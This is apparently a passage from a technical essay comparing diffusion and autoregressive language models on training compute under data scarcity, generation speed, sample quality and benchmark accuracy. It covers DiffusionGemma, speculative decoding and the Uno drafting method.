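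The largest training runs are also moving further from the crossover. Epoch AI found that the training datasets of leading language models had grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, the critical compute rises by a factor of 2.7^2.174, or about 8.7, every year. The compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. Compute will start to catch up only when the supply of new text levels off. If that supply levelled off at 100 trillion tokens and compute kept growing at the same rate, the largest runs would reach the critical compute after about nine years. But this estimate applies a formula fitted to 100 million tokens to a dataset a million times larger.

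Some languages are already short of text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that, after filtering, one large web collection contains only about 100 million tokens each for languages such as Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. The critical compute for that much text is 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 13 hours on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Even a small laboratory could therefore train a diffusion model long enough to overtake an autoregressive one.

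Ni and colleagues add clinical records and robot logs to the list of scarce data. They warn that heavy repetition increases the risk of a model memorising its training text, which is a drawback for clinical records.

A developer in one of these fields can also add text of a different kind. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of an English dataset with Python code, scores on English tasks did not fall. They recommend doubling a dataset with code and then training for four epochs, which they expect to work as well as eight times the unique text. This recipe works for autoregressive models and needs no extra compute per token. The matched comparisons with diffusion used models trained only on the scarce text, so they don't show how much of diffusion's advantage would remain against an autoregressive model trained with this recipe.

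## Generation speed, sample quality and task accuracy

Compute multiples compare models by loss, but Sahoo and colleagues argue that loss alone is the wrong basis for choosing between diffusion and autoregression, because users care about output quality and generation speed. Developers already over-train small models to make them cheaper to run, so they might also accept less efficient training for faster generation.

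This argument requires diffusion models to generate text faster on the same hardware and to do about as well on useful tasks despite a higher loss. There is good evidence that they are faster when a server has few users, but only limited evidence that the higher loss doesn't hurt their performance on tasks.

### Why generating one token at a time is slow

To generate a token, a chip reads every active parameter from memory and performs about two operations with it. Each parameter takes two bytes in the usual 16-bit format, so the chip performs about one operation per byte, as *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) calculates. An H100 GPU could perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

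An H100 reads roughly 3.3 × 10¹² bytes and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At these speeds, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4.8 milliseconds to read its parameters for each token and 0.016 milliseconds for the arithmetic. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and a single user gets at most about 206 tokens per second.

Once the chip has read the parameters, applying them to more tokens takes little extra time. A server can take advantage of this through batching, generating one token for each of many users in the same pass. A diffusion model can also take advantage of it for a single user, by working on many positions in one text at once.

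Batching and diffusion therefore compete for the same idle arithmetic. Suppose that a diffusion model of the same size processes 256 tokens per pass and finishes 20 of them, about as many as DiffusionGemma does. If each pass takes as long as the slower of reading and arithmetic, the chip produces these totals:

| Users | Autoregressive, tokens per second | Diffusion, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
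| 1 | 206 | 4,100 |
| 8 | 1,650 | 4,900 |
| 24 | 4,950 | 4,900 |
| 128 | 26,400 | 4,900 |

The diffusion model is 20 times as fast for one user, but it already uses most of the hardware's arithmetic capacity. It does about 13 times (256/20) as much arithmetic per finished token, so the autoregressive model overtakes it in total throughput at about 24 users and keeps gaining until about 300 users.

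*How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) expresses the trade-off as

tokens per second = (FLOPs per second) / (FLOPs per token)

Diffusion language models perform more FLOPs per second than autoregressive models, but also use more FLOPs per token. With one user, FLOPs per second increase by a larger factor, so diffusion generates text faster. On a busy server, autoregressive models already run near the chip's limit on FLOPs per second, so the extra FLOPs per token make diffusion slower.

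The example leaves out attention, which must read stored vectors for each user's earlier text. Batching doesn't reduce this reading because each user's text is different. With long texts, diffusion should therefore keep its advantage up to a somewhat larger number of users.

### The speed-quality frontier

Sahoo and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and quality with the compute-optimal models from their scaling study, which used budgets of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs. They varied the number of generation steps, T, for masked diffusion and for Duo, the uniform diffusion model. For the hybrid Eso-LM, they varied how many widely spaced tokens it filled in at once.

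They drew 1,000 samples without a prompt and scored them by generative perplexity, which is the perplexity that another language model (here Llama 2 7B) assigns to the samples. They measured speed on one H100, using the largest power-of-two batch size that fit in memory.

For each diffusion model, they fitted a curve to the scores:

generative perplexity = a + b × T^c

A second curve of the same form gave speed. For a target perplexity between 40 and 200, the first curve gives the number of steps needed and the second gives the speed at that number. The frontier takes the fastest model size for each target:

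| Tokens per second | Method with the best samples |
|---|---|
| Below 200 | Autoregressive |
| 200 to 400 | Duo |
| 400 to 600 | Eso-LM |
| Above 600 | Duo |

The autoregressive models produced the best samples but were slow. Masked diffusion did not produce the best samples at any speed, although it needs the least compute of the three diffusion methods to reach a given loss. Duo produces good samples in few steps because it can correct tokens it has already generated, and Eso-LM saves time by reusing earlier computation.

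These ranges are a poor guide to practical systems. On Wang and colleagues' scaling line, an autoregressive model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs has a perplexity of about 11 on real web text. Llama 2 7B should predict that text even better. Samples with a perplexity of 40 to 200 are therefore much less predictable than human writing. The speeds are also low for such small models. Gemma 4, with 3.8 billion active parameters, generates 204 tokens per second for a single user on an H100. Better-optimised code could move the boundaries of these ranges.

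Generative perplexity is also easy to game. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) points out that a model would get the best score by always producing the text with the highest probability under the scoring model. Repetitive text can also score well, according to *Generative Frontiers* (2026). Researchers therefore also report the entropy of the tokens within each sample, which falls when a sample repeats the same few words. But a model that writes the same varied paragraph every time would still do well on both measures.

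*Open CDLM* (2026) proves that a model can match another model's average loss and entropy while producing only three different texts. Every possible text of a given length can be plotted as a point, with its loss under the scoring model on one axis and its entropy on the other. A model's averages are also a point on this chart, and some triangle of three texts always contains it. A model that produced only those three texts, in the right proportions, would have exactly the same averages, so averaging over more samples would not distinguish the two models. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) shows that two texts are enough to match the best possible trade-offs between loss and entropy.

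No model on the frontier showed signs of having collapsed in this way. Entropy was broadly similar across the methods, though slightly lower for Duo. But *Generative Frontiers* warns that minor differences in entropy can completely change the rankings, so Duo's lead may partly reflect less varied text.

### Loss and task accuracy

Tests with correct answers avoid this problem. Sahoo and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens each, or about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. These are their scores in per cent:

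| Test | Chance | Autoregressive | Masked | Duo | Eso-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy | 24.7 | 72.7 | 50.5 | 53.4 | 46.0 |
| BoolQ | 50.4 | 71.9 | 62.8 | 59.6 | 53.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 26.6 | 40.4 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| PIQA | 51.6 | 78.1 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 55.6 |
| RACE | 24.2 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 26.1 |
| SIQA | 32.2 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 36.1 |
| Average of these six | 35.0 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 41.1 |
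| GSM8K, after fine-tuning | – | 62.9 | 58.8 | 65.8 | 33.4 |

The first six are multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and reading comprehension. The autoregressive model leads on all six, by almost 10 points on average. Scoring the diffusion model by a bound on its likelihood probably explains little of this gap. When Wang and colleagues replaced the bound with an exact likelihood, full-text masked diffusion gained only 0.4 points.

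GSM8K is different because the model has to write out a solution. Sahoo and colleagues first fine-tuned each model for five epochs on 385,000 worked examples. Duo, a uniform diffusion model, then scored highest, even though uniform diffusion needed about 23 times as much compute as autoregression to reach the same loss in their scaling study.

Duo answered 38 more of the 1,319 questions correctly than the autoregressive model, a lead of 2.9 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the lead could be chance. The comparison also used only one pre-trained model of each kind, and the team reported the best of several learning-rate settings. The result is better evidence that Duo can match autoregression on this task than that it is superior.

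It also does not measure fast generation. All four models generated their solutions from left to right, one token at a time, at 24.6 to 25.6 tokens per second. Duo's accuracy and speed therefore come from separate experiments, and its accuracy might fall if it generated several tokens per pass.

Wang and colleagues found a closer link between loss and accuracy when they tested the compute-optimal models at each of their five budgets on eight benchmarks. At the three largest budgets, the ranking by average accuracy was the same as the ranking by loss. From best to worst, it was: autoregression, encoder-decoder block diffusion with b = 4, encoder-decoder block diffusion with b = 32, ordinary block diffusion with b = 32, and full-text masked diffusion. At the two smallest budgets, the two rankings differed only within the noise.

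The two studies are compatible. Wang and colleagues tested models before fine-tuning, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and all their diffusion models used masking. On similar questions, Sahoo and colleagues also found that the autoregressive model did better. Even on GSM8K, it beat masked diffusion, and Eso-LM, which had the worst scaling line, came last. Only Duo departs from the order that loss predicts. Its likelihood bound may overstate its loss more than masked diffusion's bound does, and fine-tuning may have helped it more. Loss therefore seems a good guide to accuracy among autoregressive and masked models, but a less reliable one for uniform diffusion.

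Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how well pre-training predicts success when a model has to write its answers. They used autoregressive Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. Their measure was pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and one of their laws relates it to training compute:

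−ln(pass-at-k) = E + A/C^α

Here E, A and α all depend on k. Another law replaces compute with the probability the model assigns to a correct reference solution. The paper's three laws predicted the largest model's results about equally well. But the compute law's constants stabilized only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. The constants of the law based on reference solutions were stable even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target.

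Likelihood on the right text therefore consistently predicts whether an autoregressive model can solve a problem. The study included no diffusion models, so it is unknown whether one with the same likelihood would solve as many problems. Testing this would address the case against using loss to compare the two kinds of model more directly than comparing their average losses on web text.

In the fit for one attempt at GSM8K, E is about 2, which would cap the pass rate at e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, regardless of training compute. Sahoo and colleagues' fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models far exceed that, so the cap can apply only to models trained like Pythia.

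### Comparing models at equal inference compute

A faster or cheaper model can make more attempts with the same time or budget, which can make up for lower accuracy if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. If each attempt independently succeeds 30 per cent of the time, at least one of four attempts will succeed 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

Khalil and Kundu, in *Task-Dependent Inference-Compute Scaling Frontiers*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, gave the autoregressive model Qwen2.5 and the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA equal numbers of FLOPs for generating answers. The results depended on the task:

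| Task | How they combined attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Any correct attempt counts | Diffusion rose to 98.7%, autoregression levelled off at about 31% |
| GSM8K | Majority vote | Autoregression reached 97.1% and was over 10 times as efficient per FLOP |

In a constraint task, every part of the answer has to fit the others. An autoregressive model generates the answer from left to right, so an early choice can rule out a solution, whereas a diffusion model works on the whole answer at once. Left-to-right generation suits step-by-step calculations, because each line depends on the one before.

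However, diffusion doesn't automatically enable a model to solve constraint problems. DiffusionGemma solved no Sudoku puzzles before fine-tuning. Training a small set of additional weights on such puzzles raised its score to 84.4 per cent, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. We can't tell how much of that score is due to diffusion without an autoregressive model fine-tuned on the same puzzles.

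Equal FLOPs also don't mean equal time, and *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) warns against judging speed by operations alone. When a chip serves one user, diffusion's extra arithmetic uses time when the chip would otherwise be idle, so a comparison at equal FLOPs understates diffusion's speed. On a busy server, the tenfold disadvantage on GSM8K would be much closer to the real difference in processing time.

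### DiffusionGemma and speculative decoding

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind converted from Gemma 4, shows what diffusion can do for a single user. On one H100, a pass takes 13.56 milliseconds and finishes 19.74 tokens on average:

19.74 / 0.01356 ≈ 1,456 tokens per second

This is 7.1 times Gemma 4's 204. The speed-up is smaller than 19.74 because each pass takes about 2.8 times as long, partly because the chip has to read more experts. A single token uses 8 of the 128 routed experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, but 256 tokens together use about 84.

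DiffusionGemma also needed special training to generate this fast. After the first stage of its conversion, it averaged about five tokens per pass. A second stage combined reinforcement learning with distillation, which taught the model to produce in a few steps what had taken many. This raised the average to nearly 20 tokens per pass and improved the combined score on a science test and a programming test by 10 points.

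Ordinary autoregressive generation is too weak a baseline for these speeds, because autoregressive models can also use the idle computing capacity. In speculative decoding, a small, fast drafter proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. It can do so because the proposed tokens are already available, as the text is during training.

The procedure keeps the main model's probabilities exactly, so a bad drafter makes generation slower but doesn't change the quality. Suppose that after "The cat", the drafter gives "sat" a probability of 0.6 and "slept" 0.4, while the main model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The procedure always accepts "slept", but because the drafter proposes "sat" too often, it accepts "sat" only half the time (0.3/0.6) and otherwise replaces it with "slept". The final probabilities are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for "sat" and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 for "slept",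 which match the main model's.

With speculative decoding, Gemma 4 generates 303 tokens per second, which cuts DiffusionGemma's speed advantage from 7.1 times to 4.8 times. A better drafter might cut it further, since Gemma 4 averaged only 1.4 tokens per pass in these tests and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* estimates that the best speculative methods can reach three to six.

Tokens per second also ignores how many tokens a model needs. These figures are averages over seven tests of mathematics, science and programming, with speculative decoding for Gemma 4. The time is tokens divided by speed, so it is approximate:

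| Model | Average score | Tokens per answer | Tokens per second | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, with reasoning | 80.8 | 4,001 | 1,479 | 2.7 |
| DiffusionGemma, without reasoning | 72.6 | 829 | 1,512 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 89.3 | 7,207 | 303 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 4, without reasoning | 83.9 | 1,816 | 303 | 6.0 |

Gemma 4 without reasoning scored three points higher than DiffusionGemma with reasoning and took 2.2 times as long. At roughly similar accuracy, DiffusionGemma's speed advantage is therefore closer to twofold than fivefold, which is still a substantial gain for someone waiting for an answer.

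At about 32 simultaneous users, Gemma 4 begins to produce more tokens in total than DiffusionGemma. The simple calculation for an 8-billion-parameter model gave a crossover of 24 users. Google DeepMind had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for large batches, so its crossover may change.

### Uno

Diffusion can also do the drafting. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) introduced Uno, a method that trains an ordinary autoregressive model, freezes its weights and adds small matrices, called adapters, to each layer. The network turns a block of random tokens into a draft in one pass with the adapters on, and the original model then checks the draft with them off, so the output has the same distribution as the original model's.

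Training the adapters for the 8-billion-parameter model took 7 billion tokens, compared with about 23 trillion for the autoregressive weights. *K2-Horizon* uses the same design for the Uno versions of its models.

The team compared Uno with DiffusionGemma and with Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs:

| | Uno | DiffusionGemma | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | 77.1% | 70.7% | 77% |
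| AA-LCR, reasoning over long texts | 68.0% | 19.7% | 36% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 68.4% | 18.7% | – |
| Tokens per second, one user | 405 | 836 | 769 |
| Tokens per second, many users | 5,255 | 1,136 | 1,197 |

Uno beat DiffusionGemma on every test except AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, where Uno scored 14.3 and DiffusionGemma 17.7. Uno also beat Mercury 2 on all the shared tests of tool use, programming and long-text reasoning. But Uno's accuracy comes from its autoregressive weights, so these scores mostly compare different underlying models. Gemma 4 scored 82.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond, higher than Uno.

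The speed comparison with Mercury 2 is also uneven. Mercury 2's many-user figure comes from an outside tracker, and the paper describes a similar figure as a test with ten requests at a time. Uno's figure comes from the largest batch that fits on an H200, a GPU with more memory than the H100. DiffusionGemma is slower in these tests than in Google's, at least partly because they used 16-bit numbers and Google's used 8-bit ones.

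Comparing Uno with its own autoregressive model is more informative. It was about 2.2 times as fast for one user and 1.5 times as fast with 64, the largest batch the original model could handle. The team also added adapters to Qwen3-8B and compared the result with two other speculative methods, EAGLE-3, which has an autoregressive drafter, and DFlash, which has a separate diffusion drafter:

| Method on Qwen3-8B | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens per second, largest batch |
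|---|---|---|
| No drafting (calculated from the reported speed-ups) | about 180 | about 3,600 |
| EAGLE-3 | 284 | 4,944 |
| DFlash | 370 | 5,351 |
| Uno | 445 | 5,733 |

Uno is 2.5 times as fast as plain generation for one user and 1.6 times as fast at the largest batch. Compared with EAGLE-3, it is 1.6 times as fast for one user and 1.16 times as fast at the largest batch. EAGLE-3 therefore achieves much of the gain over plain generation without diffusion, especially on a busy server.

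*Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (2026) tested Uno with one, two and four diffusion steps per draft. One step gave the best combinations of accuracy and response time on both benchmarks. This fits Uno's training to recover a block in a single step. Extra steps take time, but they can help drafters trained as complete diffusion models.

Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, by Fu and colleagues, can generate text from left to right, by diffusion, or by drafting with diffusion and checking the draft autoregressively, so a server can change modes as the number of users changes. The 8-billion-parameter model produced six times as many tokens per pass as Qwen3-8B and had four times its throughput. Unlike Uno, it uses one set of weights trained for all three modes, so it doesn't preserve the original model's output exactly.

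For a design like Uno's, the compute multiple for loss no longer matters, because the autoregressive weights alone determine quality and diffusion adds only a little training. It still matters for models that generate by diffusion without an autoregressive check. Their remaining advantage is speed when serving a single user, where DiffusionGemma was about twice as fast as Uno.
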